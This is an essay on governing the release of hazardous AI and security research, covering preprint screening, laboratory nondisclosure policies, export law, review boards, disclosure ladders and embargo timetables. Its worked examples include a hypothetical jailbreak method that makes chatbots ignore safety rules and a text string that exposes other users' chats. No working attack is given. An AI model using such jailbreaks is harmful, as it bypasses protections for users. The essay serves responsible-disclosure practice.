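### What preprint servers screen for

A preprint server can act earlier than a conference because it decides whether to host a file. Biology has gone furthest in screening submissions. According to openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), human experts check submissions to those two servers for "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate work that someone could use to cause serious harm, and for purely computational work that might pose a biosecurity risk. Staff sometimes decide that researchers should share a paper after peer review instead of as a preprint.

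A paper describing an AI model that designs toxins could face this screening, but its authors could instead upload it to arXiv, the preprint server that most AI researchers use. Its moderators check mainly that a submission is scholarly and in the right subject area, so a drafter should not count on them to catch dangerous content. A refusal from bioRxiv keeps the paper off only that server. openRxiv has not said how many papers its experts turn away or where those papers go next.

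### Closed by default, or case by case

Laboratories can write broader rules because they control what their staff say as well as what they publish. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then worked mainly on the theory of keeping very capable AI safe, adopted one of the broadest. Its *2018 Update*, by executive director Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would remain "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them, usually because MIRI expected a specific benefit to safety. The rule doesn't need to list formats because it covers any disclosure outside the organisation, including telling a visitor about a result over lunch.

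Soares argued that nobody could predict which theoretical insights would speed up AI development. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors cannot mislead anyone. Interval arithmetic makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster, and MIRI would want to spread such an insight widely. Others might resemble probability theory, which turned out to be central to discovering machine learning. Since it could take years to tell the two kinds apart, Soares favoured long delays.

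The policy also changed when researchers had to assess an idea's possible misuse. Before, staff tended to avoid ideas they had not assessed. MIRI moved the assessment from before telling colleagues to before telling outsiders, and staff who tried closed retreats reported thinking more freely. Those are the impressions of people who favoured the policy, but a clause that covers talk between colleagues will still slow research more than one that covers only outside disclosure.

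Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get criticism from outsiders, work with other groups and raise money. Other researchers would have less time to build on whatever it eventually released, or might waste effort rediscovering it. The trouble with donors did appear in the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, where a reader complained that withheld work made the organisation hard to assess. An employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was not the reason MIRI published no exhaustive list of its work, and said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. Soares had predicted that the policy would speed up research. This project does not support that prediction, although a speculative project can fail under any disclosure policy.

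It is unclear whether the policy still stands. MIRI (2024) reported that it had begun scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and now focused on informing policymakers and the public, but it did not mention the 2018 rule. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same priority and adds that some technical research continues. The employee in the fundraiser discussion wrote that MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research "years ago" but did not say whether it had since stopped. The rule may well still apply, but to much less research.

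Anthropic has said that it decides case by case what to publish, weighing each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating AI capabilities. It treats no research area as automatically safe to publish, and difficult cases go through a formal review for information hazards. Anthropic has published little about this procedure, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it still applies, or whether a talk or forum comment counts as a release. A later section describes a policy from another AI company, Conjecture, that covers conversations.

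OpenAI's position in 2018 was vaguer. Its charter, quoted in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), said OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". This forecast gives researchers no rule to follow, and it is unclear whether "traditional publishing" includes blog posts and product announcements.

The default matters because it decides what happens when nobody is paying attention. Under a conference's rules, a paper goes ahead unless someone objects, so an inattentive reviewer can let a harmful one through. MIRI's rule keeps a result internal unless someone acts to release it, which means useful work can go unpublished through neglect. For a group whose findings are mostly harmless, withholding useful results would be the more common mistake. Keeping results internal by default makes more sense for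 a single project that the group already considers dangerous.

### What export law counts as published

States have had to define publication for a different purpose. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) restrict the export of certain American goods, software and technical knowledge, including civilian items with military uses. They do not apply to most unclassified technology or software once it is "published", which the definition in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* explains as "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The definition then gives examples:

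- subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy one
- libraries and other collections open to the public
- unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar or trade show that the interested public can generally attend
- public dissemination in any form, including a post on a public website
- submission to co-authors, editors, reviewers or organisers of an open conference, if the author intends the work to become public once accepted

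A preprint, a public blog post or slides handed out at an open conference would normally qualify, but a message in a private chat would not. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information*, a guide for its researchers, adds issued patents and some basic research to the list, but warns that whether material counts as public depends on the applicable regulations and the circumstances.

AI laboratories can lose the exemption by restricting who receives their work. A method that a laboratory publishes openly normally falls outside the EAR. If the laboratory decides the method is too dangerous to publish and sends it to ten trusted groups abroad instead, that does not count as publication, and the regulations may apply. The laboratory may still need no permission, because many technologies can go to most countries without a licence. But anyone writing a policy that allows restricted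 sharing should have an export lawyer read it.

Two exceptions keep some published material under state control. The first covers some encryption software. The second covers computer files for making certain firearms, if someone posts them online in a form "ready for insertion" into a machine that can produce the weapon. It does not cover a written description of the gun. This distinction resembles the one between a paper and model weights, because the firearm files and the weights both leave the user little work to do.

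Another country's rules could exempt technology that is already public but require a licence to release a listed technology for the first time. Under the American definition, publishing a technology usually removes it from export control. A research group with members in both countries should not assume that an exemption in one applies in the other.

A drafter can borrow the structure of the American export rules, which give a general definition of publication followed by examples. But a broad definition there exempts more information from export controls, while a broad definition of disclosure in a policy sends more information to review.

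### The drafter's choices

**Listing formats or defining disclosure.** A list is easy to follow. A student who reads "papers, preprints and code" knows that a preprint needs clearance, but may conclude that a podcast does not. Someone also has to amend the list whenever researchers take up a new channel. A general definition, such as "making a finding available to anyone outside the group", covers every channel but leaves people unsure whether ordinary conversation counts. The EAR combines a general definition with examples, which handles both problems reasonably well if the examples follow words like "such as" and include at least one informal format. Readers tend to treat examples as the whole rule, so if every example is a kind of paper, staff will apply the policy only to papers.

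A scope clause needs to specify which hazards can delay an output. NeurIPS asks authors to consider a long list, from weapons and fraud to discrimination and environmental damage. This suits a discussion of consequences, but a laboratory that held back every finding that involved some environmental damage would publish very little. MIRI and Anthropic worry about speeding up AI capabilities, which outsiders may not regard as a harm. If the clause refers only to "sensitive" or "harmful" information, a manager can apply it to results that merely embarrass the company. If it is too specific, it directs readers to the dangerous ideas. The public policy can name broad categories, and the group can keep detailed examples in a document for staff.

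The clause should say who is bound by the policy. Staff are the easy case. Outside collaborators need to agree in writing before they receive the finding, because the group has little to bargain with afterwards. The policy has to cover former staff, or it will protect a finding only until someone who knows it changes jobs. A permanent duty is harder to defend, since it could bind people for decades after the finding became common knowledge. A fixed term limited to particular findings is fairer, though local employment law may shorten it. The clause should also mention AI agents, because they can post code without anyone typing it. NeurIPS holds authors responsible for the entire content of a paper, whatever tools they used, and a laboratory can similarly hold whoever runs an agent responsible for what it releases.

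The clause should exempt private reports to the maker of a flawed system, because coordinated disclosure is impossible if researchers need weeks of clearance before warning the company. It should also exempt reports of danger or wrongdoing to public authorities. Information that is already public should probably be exempt too, but that exemption needs careful wording. If it covers every public fact, an employee can leak a finding and then discuss it freely. An output can also combine scattered public facts into something more useful to an attacker than any of them was alone.

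### A model clause and five tests

The clause below is for a laboratory or university group, since a conference could not enforce most of it.

> (1) This policy applies when anyone it binds reveals or confirms a finding or detail that the group has not cleared for release to anyone the policy does not bind. It applies in any format, including a paper or its submission, a post or comment, a talk or slide, code, data or model weights, a message, and a spoken answer. (2) It covers findings and details that could substantially help someone injure people, break into computer systems or commit large-scale fraud. Embarrassment and commercial value are not reasons to withhold anything under this policy. (3) It binds staff and students, as well as contractors, visitors and collaborators who agree to it in writing. They are responsible for anything their AI tools release. For two years after people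 leave, the policy still applies to findings they learned here. (4) It does not restrict private reports to the maker of a flawed system, or reports of danger or wrongdoing to public authorities. It also does not restrict repeating facts that others have lawfully made public, unless the new output makes those facts substantially easier to misuse. (5) Anyone bound by this policy must get clearance before making a disclosure it covers, and must ask when unsure.

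A group that worries about dangerous AI development would add it to the second paragraph. The two-year term is a placeholder. The fourth paragraph lets an employee go to a regulator but not to a newspaper. The section on enforcement and misuse discusses this restriction.

Suppose the group that cloned voices from three seconds of speech has cleared a paper that leaves out one training step. Without the step, the method needs several minutes of speech.

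If a student uploads a preprint of an early draft that still describes the step, the first paragraph clearly applies. The student needs clearance for that version, even if reviewers have already cleared another. If the uploader is instead a co-author at another university who never signed the clause, it does not bind them. The group could complain to that university but could not discipline the co-author.

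A stranger on a forum guesses the missing step and asks whether the guess is right, and a researcher replies, "You're getting warm." A clause that covered only revealing a finding might miss this reply, because it contains no technical information, but a clause that includes the word "confirms" covers it. A comment that links to the cleared paper and answers a question from its text needs no further clearance.

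Suppose the group has cleared a talk based on its summary, and the speaker later adds a slide with a graph whose label names the step. The label is a new detail, so the slide needs its own clearance. Showing the slide at an internal seminar is fine if everyone in the room is bound, but it is a disclosure if a guest from another company hasn't signed.

A code commit is a saved change to a program, kept in a shared record called a repository. If an engineer's AI agent commits the training step to a public repository, the step is disclosed immediately and the engineer is responsible. A commit to a private repository is harmless until someone makes the repository public, which may be a year later and exposes every earlier commit. USENIX warns authors that commit history can reveal their identity, and the history can just as easily reveal a deleted training step. The engineer therefore needs clearance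 for the history as well as the current code.

If a podcast interviewer asks what made the difference and the researcher describes the step, the clause covers the answer. But nobody can clear an answer before the question is asked, so the researcher has to agree with a reviewer beforehand on what to avoid, and decline to discuss it if it comes up. A vaguer answer, such as "It was much easier than we expected," is harder to judge because it reveals no method but might encourage a fraudster to try. This wording probably allows the remark, because encouragement falls well short of substantial help. A clause strict enough to forbid it would also stop researchers from telling the public how close such fraud might be.

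## Deciding which outputs get reviewed, and how closely

A scope clause that covers every format brings hundreds of outputs a year under the policy, and most of them are harmless. The group then needs a cheap way to find the few that are not. One workable procedure has five steps:

1. The author answers a few questions about the output.
2. Someone outside the project gives it a first pass, and either clears it or refers it to full review.
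3. Several reviewers read a referred output closely.
4. The reviewers, or the managers they advise, decide what to release, when and to whom.
5. An author or reviewer who disagrees can appeal.

Most outputs should get no further than the second step.

### The author's own check

Authors know their work best, and asking them takes little effort. Some conferences do so with a checklist. *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to assess whether research is reproducible, includes a typical one. One item is whether the authors describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. *ARA* marks this item as not applicable, on the grounds that its method and dataset carry no such risk. That is probably right, but the item mentions only data and models, so authors who explained an attack entirely in words could give the same answer.

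*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which measures how people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite, contains a fuller self-assessment. Its authors concede that manipulators could reuse parts of the method, such as its way of identifying valuable targets. They published because companies already sell this kind of manipulation, because defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do, and because nobody could otherwise judge how serious the problem is. They withheld their content-generation templates and other tools that would make manipulation easier. Writing the reasons down lets others dispute them, which is important because people who have spent months on a project are rarely neutral about publishing it.

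The author's check works best at the start of a project. By the time reviewers see a paper, the authors have usually collected the data and run the experiments. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced 446 papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and that reappeared in public after the conference rejected them or the authors withdrew them. In 83% of them, the authors had not changed the methods or procedures that caused the concern. The study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and most of the flags concerned issues such as fairness or privacy rather than information hazards. It still suggests that late criticism mostly changes how people write about their work.

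An organisation can start early by giving each project a risk level. In its report on its workshops with Partnership on AI, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggested that AI researchers might copy the biosafety levels of American laboratories, which match precautions to danger, and attach a publication strategy to each level. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, describes a similar system in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Every new project there starts at the highest level of privacy, and staff have to justify lowering it. The project's level can then apply to any talk or post about it before anyone starts writing.

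### Five questions for the first pass

The reader who does the first pass needs to know what is new in the output, how usable it is, who will see it, whether a defence exists, and whether the group could undo the release. Suppose a group has found a way of writing prompts that makes several companies' chatbots ignore their safety rules. The answers depend partly on the format:

| Question | Paper | Blog post | Talk | Code |
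|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is new? | The method and how often it works | Perhaps nothing beyond the paper, but a screenshot may show a complete prompt | Perhaps a live demonstration | A program that writes the prompts |
| How usable is it? | A skilled reader needs a day or two | Anyone can copy a legible prompt | As usable as whatever appears on the slides | Anyone can run it at once |
| Who will see it? | Mostly specialists | Anyone, especially if staff promote it | The room, and anyone who finds a recording | People looking for a tool |
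| Does a defence exist? | Only if the companies can train their chatbots to resist the method | Companies can quickly block one known prompt | The same as for the post, if the speaker shows one prompt | Blocking one prompt does little, because the program writes more |
| Can the group undo the release? | No | It can delete the post, but copies survive | It can ask the organisers not to post the recording | No |

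The person screening an output should first check whether it adds anything new, because that settles most cases. A summary of cleared work, for example, needs only a few minutes. An output needs full review if it adds something that could help people do serious harm and no good defence exists. The audience and whether the release could be undone matter mainly in close cases. A screener who is still unsure after 15 minutes should refer the output for further review.

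The reader should also write down a reason. In 2022, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 362 main-track papers for ethics review and gave no area of concern for 80 of them. The next year, the conference required reviewers to name at least one. With a reason, the full reviewers know where to look, and it is possible to check later whether the first pass is working.

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) acknowledges that a conference's ordinary reviewers will miss some papers that need a closer ethics review. A laboratory can miss fewer by assigning the first review to someone who looks only for hazards.

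### Full review by a board

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann et al., 2023) proposes that each leading AI laboratory set up a "Catastrophic Risk Review Board". The board would have at least one member each from the technical safety team, the security team and the governance team, which studies policy and long-term risks. It would consider the laboratory's most important decisions about sharing information, whatever the kind of project.

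In Wasil and colleagues' worked example, five volunteers from the safety teams read a paper's abstract, skim the relevant sections and decide whether the paper is exempt. If it isn't, they read it properly, consider the short-term and long-term consequences, and write to the laboratory's leaders recommending that they publish it, withhold it, or publish it without certain details. Wasil and colleagues let each laboratory decide whether the board's advice is binding.

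Skimming the abstract works less well for formats other than papers. A speaker often writes the abstract of a talk months before the slides, and a code release may have no summary at all. For a talk, the board needs the slides and some idea of what the speaker will say if the audience asks for more.

Wasil and colleagues suggest a time limit, such as two weeks, so that the board does not hold up publication. The policy should also say what happens when the board misses the deadline. Passing the case to a named manager avoids treating silence as permission, which would let dangerous work through when the board is busy, or as refusal, which would let the board block work by ignoring it.

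Board members may fear retaliation if they oppose something their leaders are eager to publish. Wasil and colleagues hope that leaders will support the board openly and take its advice seriously. Requiring leaders to write down their reasons whenever they overrule the board would also help.

Before a major decision, the researchers would also fill in a questionnaire. In it, they imagine that the release has caused a catastrophe and describe what happened. If they can tell a fairly plausible story, they should consider releasing the work in another way. They also describe how they would react if a different group released the same work. If that release would help them build more powerful AI or push them to move faster, their own would probably do the same to competitors. They then consider what would happen if every group released this kind of work, and whether a partial release would achieve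 most of the benefit. Finally, they propose what to release, to whom, when, how and why.

The evidence for questionnaires comes from other fields. Wasil and colleagues cite reviews that found health care checklists improve the detection of safety risks and reduce fatal complications. They add that some of these checklists consist of well-defined steps, while judging how a paper will affect AI development is much less straightforward. The benefit may therefore not carry over. Researchers may also treat the questionnaire as a formality or use it to justify a decision they have already made.

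The questionnaire defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills 1,000 people or causes $1 billion in losses. The string of text that exposes chatbot conversations would probably do far less harm than that. A group whose scope clause covers fraud or computer break-ins needs a lower threshold.

### Choices between release and refusal

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) arranges the reviewers' options in a four-level "disclosure ladder" designed for AI safety research, where outsiders need enough evidence to check the claims.

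| Level | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Release the code, the evaluation method, the overall results and any data they can legally share |
| L1, public with redactions | Release the material without the risky prompts, weights or attack details, and record why |
| L2, controlled access | Give the sensitive material to vetted outsiders who accept terms on its use |
| L3, delayed release | Announce that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk falls or defences exist |

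L0 to L2 differ in who receives what, and L3 is about timing, so a group can combine them. For example, it could publish a redacted paper now, give the complete data to a few vetted teams, and release everything next year.

Redaction works when authors can separate the dangerous part of a paper from the rest. They can usually cut a list of working prompts without spoiling the argument, but if the central idea is the hazard, removing it will leave little of value.

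Controlled access suits evidence that someone needs to check. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that the conference let a confidential panel of five to seven people examine sensitive evidence. The panel would consist mainly of staff from government AI safety institutes and academics without ties to the leading companies. Its members would work in a secure environment that logged their access and prohibited local copies, then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on how well the evidence supports the submitted paper's claims. Authors who could not share their evidence even with the panel could mention the claim it supports as context, but could not use that claim to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

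That last rule puts authors at a disadvantage when they withhold evidence, which should discourage them from exaggerating the danger of showing it. Companies already do something like this. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic has committed to giving outside reviewers private versions of its risk reports. For a talk, the equivalent is a closed seminar for people who have agreed to keep the details confidential.

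Delaying publication helps if something useful happens during the wait, such as companies fixing their systems. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research. According to the report, as quoted by Slashdot, the company now holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. A fixed delay may protect a commercial lead, but there is no particular reason to expect a defence to exist after six months. If the concern is a hazard, it makes more sense to tie the release to an event and set a date for reconsidering if the event never happens.

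### Delayed release with a private timestamp

Researchers dislike delay partly because another group may publish first and take the credit. Wasil and colleagues propose a remedy they call "responsive release". Researchers write up a potentially dangerous finding, timestamp the paper and store it in an encrypted private repository with a short statement of why they are not publishing it. They publish both documents when another team publishes the same finding or something sufficiently similar. If nobody has done so after a set period, they can choose to publish anyway.

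In the seventeenth century, the scientist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, which established the date of his discovery without revealing it. Researchers today can do the same by publishing a digital fingerprint of a paper, a short code calculated from the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the paper, but anyone who later receives the paper can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed.

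Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that the credit would be incomplete, because other researchers and the press would probably divide their attention between the two papers. Someone also has to decide what counts as similar enough. The scheme could hold back findings that would help safety researchers, so Wasil and colleagues would let a team argue for an exemption.

The scheme also needs to cover findings that the other team announces outside a paper, such as in a blog post that leaves out the method. In that case, the first group should release no more detail than the other team has made public, and hold a new review before releasing more. If only papers triggered release, the repository would stay closed even after the result was public. If the post triggered release of the first group's full paper, attackers would get the missing method.

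### Recording a decision and appealing it

Navaie would have a committee decide on each restriction. It would include the project's lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one external expert. The members would sign a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how serious the harm is
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
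- which level of the ladder applies
- when the committee will reconsider

If any part is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. Navaie puts the burden of proof on people who want to withhold material, while Apollo Research puts it on people who want to share. Navaie mainly worries that researchers will use "information hazard" as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. That worry is reasonable when the research claims to show that a system is safe, but a group that mostly studies attacks has more reason to follow Apollo.

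The committee would then add an entry to a public log, listing the kinds of material withheld, the level, the date for reconsidering and the members' names. Navaie thinks that revealing that a restriction exists, and the basic reason for it, will not defeat it. That is true of most redactions, but sometimes the existence of a method is what attackers would most like to know. The group could then keep the entry private and let an outside auditor read it.

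Publishing names is meant to make committee members careful, but the log only includes restrictions, so members who approve a dangerous paper aren't publicly named. This would give members who already fear annoying their employer another reason to approve. An internal record of every full review, naming both those who approved and those who objected, would be fairer.

Under Navaie's rules, people can challenge a restriction because it is too broad, because the committee was not independent enough, or because the date for reconsidering it has passed. A new committee then hears the appeal, and at least half its members must have had no part in the first decision. A laboratory of ten people will struggle to find enough uninvolved members, and bringing in outsiders means telling more people about the hazard. Two small groups could agree in advance to hear each other's appeals.

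An appeal against release has to come before the output goes out, so if a reviewer dissents, the group should wait a day or two. Someone should then compare the final version with the one reviewers approved. Nishi and colleagues found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still change their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected.

### What review costs in an illustrative laboratory

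The laboratory in this example is invented, and its figures are round guesses. Its staff produce 60 papers, 200 blog posts and 300 talks a year. A full review takes 18 staff hours (six for each of three reviewers), and a first pass takes 15 minutes.

Full review of every paper, with no check on anything else, takes 1,080 hours a year. A first pass on all 560 outputs takes 140 hours. If a tenth of them go on to full review, those 56 take another 1,008 hours, for a total of 1,148. The laboratory can therefore cover every format with about 6% more time, if it stops giving every paper a full review.

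Suppose that 12 of the year's outputs are hazardous, three of them papers, and that full review catches 90% of the hazardous outputs it covers. Reviewing only papers then catches 2.7 of the 12 on average. If the first pass flags a share *s* of the hazardous outputs, the wider scheme catches 12 × *s* × 0.9, or 10.8*s*, which is more than 2.7 when *s* is above a quarter. A first pass that picked outputs at random would flag a tenth of the hazardous ones.

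The total number of hazards and the 90% cancel out of this comparison. What matters is the share of the danger that is in papers, and the first pass has to spot a larger share than that. Other assumptions change the hours or the share:

| Changed assumption | Hours, papers only | Hours, every format | Share of hazards the first pass must spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,080 | 1,148 | 25% |
| Nine of the 12 hazardous outputs are papers | 1,080 | 1,148 | 75% |
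| A hazardous paper does three times as much harm as a hazardous post or talk | 1,080 | 1,148 | 50% |
| Full review catches only 60% of hazards in posts and talks | 1,080 | 1,148 | 33% |
| A first pass takes an hour | 1,080 | 1,568 | 25% |
| The first pass refers 4% of outputs | 1,080 | 543 | 25% |
| The first pass refers 20% of outputs | 1,080 | 2,156 | 25% |
| Full review takes 50 hours | 3,000 | 2,940 | 25% |

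Two of these figures have some basis in practice. NeurIPS reviewers flagged about 3% of submissions for ethics review in 2021, when two ethics reviewers read each flagged paper, and just under 4% in 2023. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that their confidential panel would need 40 to 60 hours per paper. Once a full review takes more than 35 hours, the wider scheme takes less time overall. Referring only 4% of outputs saves a lot of time, but a reader who refers so few will probably miss more hazards.

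The share that a first pass would spot is hard to know. Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 flagged papers and found that in most, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. A reviewer picked at random from one of these panels would have raised it between a fifth and a third of the time, which is uncomfortably close to the 25% that the example requires. Those reviewers were mainly judging scientific merit, so a reader who looks only for hazards should do better. But the study could not count concerns that every reviewer missed, which would lower the rate.

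Adding a second reader is the improvement that takes the least time, another 140 hours. If each reader independently spots a quarter of the hazards, together they spot 44%. If the referral rate stays at a tenth, the laboratory would catch 4.7 hazards instead of 2.7. The real gain would be smaller, because two colleagues with the same training miss some of the same hazards. The alternative, a full review for every paper and a first pass for everything else, would take 2,105 hours.

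Wasil and colleagues expected much less work than this, estimating that a board would send only three to ten major decisions to full review at the publishing rates of the time. This example treats that estimate as a yearly figure. They noted that OpenAI's research index listed 18 publications for 2022, many of them irrelevant to catastrophic risk, and that DeepMind published more. They also pointed out that the board can choose how many cases to take, so the estimate partly reflects a limit the board would set for itself.

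Ten full reviews are too few once posts and talks are included, if each one covers a single output, at least when the laboratory also reviews for harms short of catastrophe. They could catch at most nine of the 12 hazards, and only if the first pass never referred anything harmless. NeurIPS (2022) reported that 31 of the 81 dataset papers flagged for ethics review had confirmed problems. At that rate, ten full reviews would include about four of the hazards.

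The estimate may still be about right as a count of findings. If the 12 hazardous outputs all came from four findings, the board could hold four full reviews and decide in each one which details staff may reveal in any format. The first-pass reviewer would then check each later post or talk against that decision. Speakers would also not have to wait two weeks for the board to read slides about work it has already considered.

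### Standing rules for social media posts

Even a first-pass review is impractical for social media posts. If the laboratory has 100 researchers who each write four posts a week for 50 weeks, they write 20,000 posts a year. Checking each for 15 minutes would take 5,000 hours, roughly three people's working year. Most checks would take longer than writing the post. Researchers would also be unlikely to wait a day for permission to join a conversation.

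The laboratory can instead give staff standing rules, which say in advance what they may post without asking:

- Staff may link to any cleared output and repeat what it contains, unless reviewers asked them not to promote it.
- New results, prompts, code and images need a first pass, and screenshots count as images.
- Staff do not confirm or correct an outsider's guess about a withheld detail.
- When reviewers clear a sensitive paper, they also approve the text of the announcement.
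- Anyone who is unsure asks a named colleague, who answers the same day.

Under these rules, a researcher could describe the cleared paper on chatbot prompts and debate it with critics without further review. A screenshot of a prompt that worked would need a first pass before it was posted, even in a short post. The laboratory could also read one in every hundred posts after publication, which would take 50 hours a year. These checks would come too late to stop a harmful post from spreading, but they would show which rules staff misunderstand.

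## Keeping papers, blog posts and talks on one timetable

A finding can come out too soon even if reviewers have cleared every paper, blog post and talk about it. Coordinated disclosure usually involves an embargo, an agreed period during which nobody makes the finding public. The embargo ends for everyone as soon as one publication or talk reveals the flaw, so holding a paper until September protects nobody if a talk reveals the flaw in June.

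The real disclosure date is the date of the earliest output that gives attackers enough information. Deciding how much is enough takes judgement. One output may reveal that a flaw exists weeks before another shows how to exploit it. Revealing only that the flaw exists does less damage, but it gives capable people a place to start guessing.

### A timetable for one flaw

Suppose a research group finds a string of text that makes a company's chatbot expose other customers' conversations. The group gives the company 90 days to fix the flaw and plans to keep the string itself private for another 30 days.

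| Day | Step | How it could end the embargo early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The group privately notifies the company and lists every date below | Someone files the report in a public bug tracker |
| 10 | The group submits a paper to a conference | A reviewer passes it on, or the conference posts submissions online during review |
| 40 | Organisers of a security conference publish the title and summary of the group's talk | The title names the chatbot and what it can be made to do |
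| 75 | The speaker sends the slides to the organisers | The organisers copy or post them before the talk |
| 90 | The embargo on the flaw ends, and the preprint and blog post appear without the string | The preprint server posts the paper sooner than expected, or a colleague publishes the draft post by mistake |
| 97 | The talk | A live demonstration or an answer reveals the string 23 days early |
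| 120 | The group releases its code and the string | Someone opens the private repository too soon |

The talk title is easy to overlook because it is so short. If it reads "Reading Strangers' Chats With One Line of Text" and the summary names the product, the company has had 40 days to fix the flaw instead of 90, and postponing the preprint would not restore the other 50. A title such as "Testing Privacy in Deployed Chatbots" reveals much less, and the speaker can ask the organisers to change it after the fix.

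Authors can leave the attack string out of the submitted paper, since reviewers seldom need a working attack to judge the research. They should upload the preprint only when they would accept it going online that day, because the server's staff decide exactly when it appears.

One person should keep the timetable and tell the company and all the co-authors whenever a date moves. The company needs the dates because its own announcement can end the embargo as easily as a researcher's post. If something leaks, the group should bring forward a short warning that tells users how to protect themselves. The warning should still leave out the string, unless the leak included it.

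The extra 30 days are a practice from ordinary software, where users need time to install a fix. A company that runs its own chatbot can protect every user at once, so the group could shorten the wait. The group should keep the full 30 days if the string might also work on other companies' chatbots, or on downloaded models that nobody can repair remotely.

### Talks that came first

Ron Fouchier's group announced its contagious bird flu in a talk in Malta before any reviewer had ruled on the paper, which the group submitted at about the same time. Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus (2012) write in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* that they described their data there, "although not in complete detail", to inform other flu researchers and policymakers. They had consulted their collaborators, the conference organisers and staff at the US agency that funded them.

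On 12 September 2011, Fouchier told hundreds of people that the virus now spread through the air between ferrets about as easily as seasonal flu, according to a reporter who was in the room (*What Really Happened in Malta This September*, Scientific American). He declined to give the exact locations of the mutations.

The US advisory board's recommendation became public on 20 December, 14 weeks after the talk. According to an official statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board wanted the general conclusions published without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Fouchier had therefore already presented roughly the conclusions the board was willing to release, without much of the detail it wanted removed.

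But few people had read the manuscript, so hardly anyone could check the alarming impression the talk had left. At a public meeting in Washington in February 2012, Fouchier said that ferrets infected through the air did not die and that, if anything, the virus "spreads poorly", as reported in CIDRAP's *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies*. US officials planned to reconvene the board to consider the new data. In March the board reversed its advice, and in April the government agreed that both disputed papers should appear in full, according to Akst, in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*. When it reversed its advice, the board also had revised versions of the papers, so the February talk was not its only new information.

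A policy should require reviewers to read the fullest version of a finding before anyone presents a shorter one. They can then clear a talk as an extract from the paper, after checking that it does not mislead.

In August 2008, a court tried to stop a talk at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas, after its slides were already in circulation. Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to present weaknesses they had found in the fare cards of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Boston's public transport. The talk, whose public description began "Want free subway rides for life?", was scheduled for 10 August.

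Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014) recounts the events from the court records. After learning of the planned talk, the MBTA met the students on 5 August. The students would not hand over their presentation, but they agreed to write a summary of the flaws and removed the line about free rides from the talk's description. The MBTA sued on 8 August. The next day, a Saturday, a federal judge barred the students for ten days from sharing information that would materially help anyone get around the fare system.

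At that hearing, the judge tried to find out what the talk would add to the slides. The students' lawyer answered that the slides contained its full substance, according to *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on Aug. 9, 2008* (2008). The MBTA's lawyer then pointed to one slide that announced a demonstration and another that directed readers to a website for code. The students' lawyer said that the general techniques were already public and that her clients would withhold the one detail an attacker needed. The judge was not persuaded by an argument that there was "nothing new except what's new and what's new isn't new".

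By then the order could achieve little, because the conference had given attendees the slides on CDs and they were also online (Edge, 2008, *Injunction lifted against MIT students*). The MBTA itself then put the students' confidential report into the open court record, including details they had meant to leave out of the talk. On 19 August a second judge lifted the order, finding that the computer-crime law behind it probably did not apply to a talk. The EFF, a digital rights group that represented the students, argued that the weakness would have remained whether or not the students discussed it. That is true, but the MBTA told the court that it needed five months for repairs, and publicity could have increased fraud in the meantime.

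A policy should treat a talk as published on the day the organisers receive the slides, and require both review and notice to the maker before then.

### Guesses and leaks

An embargo can also fail because outsiders work out the secret. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use to find each other. Attackers could use the flaw to send people to fake websites. Software makers released a coordinated fix on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until his talk on 6 August.

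Halvar Flake, who ran a security company, published a guess at the flaw on 21 July. In *DNS Speculation* (Flake, 2008), he praised the coordinated fix but objected to the "discussion blackout". He argued that if a person with some background in security would need *N* days to work out the flaw, a clever criminal with money at stake might need only *N*/4. While everyone keeps quiet, nobody learns what *N* is. If *N* is four, the criminal has the answer after one day, and the rest of the month gives people only "a warm and fuzzy feeling". Flake had spent a few minutes every other evening on the problem and thought his guess was almost certainly wrong.

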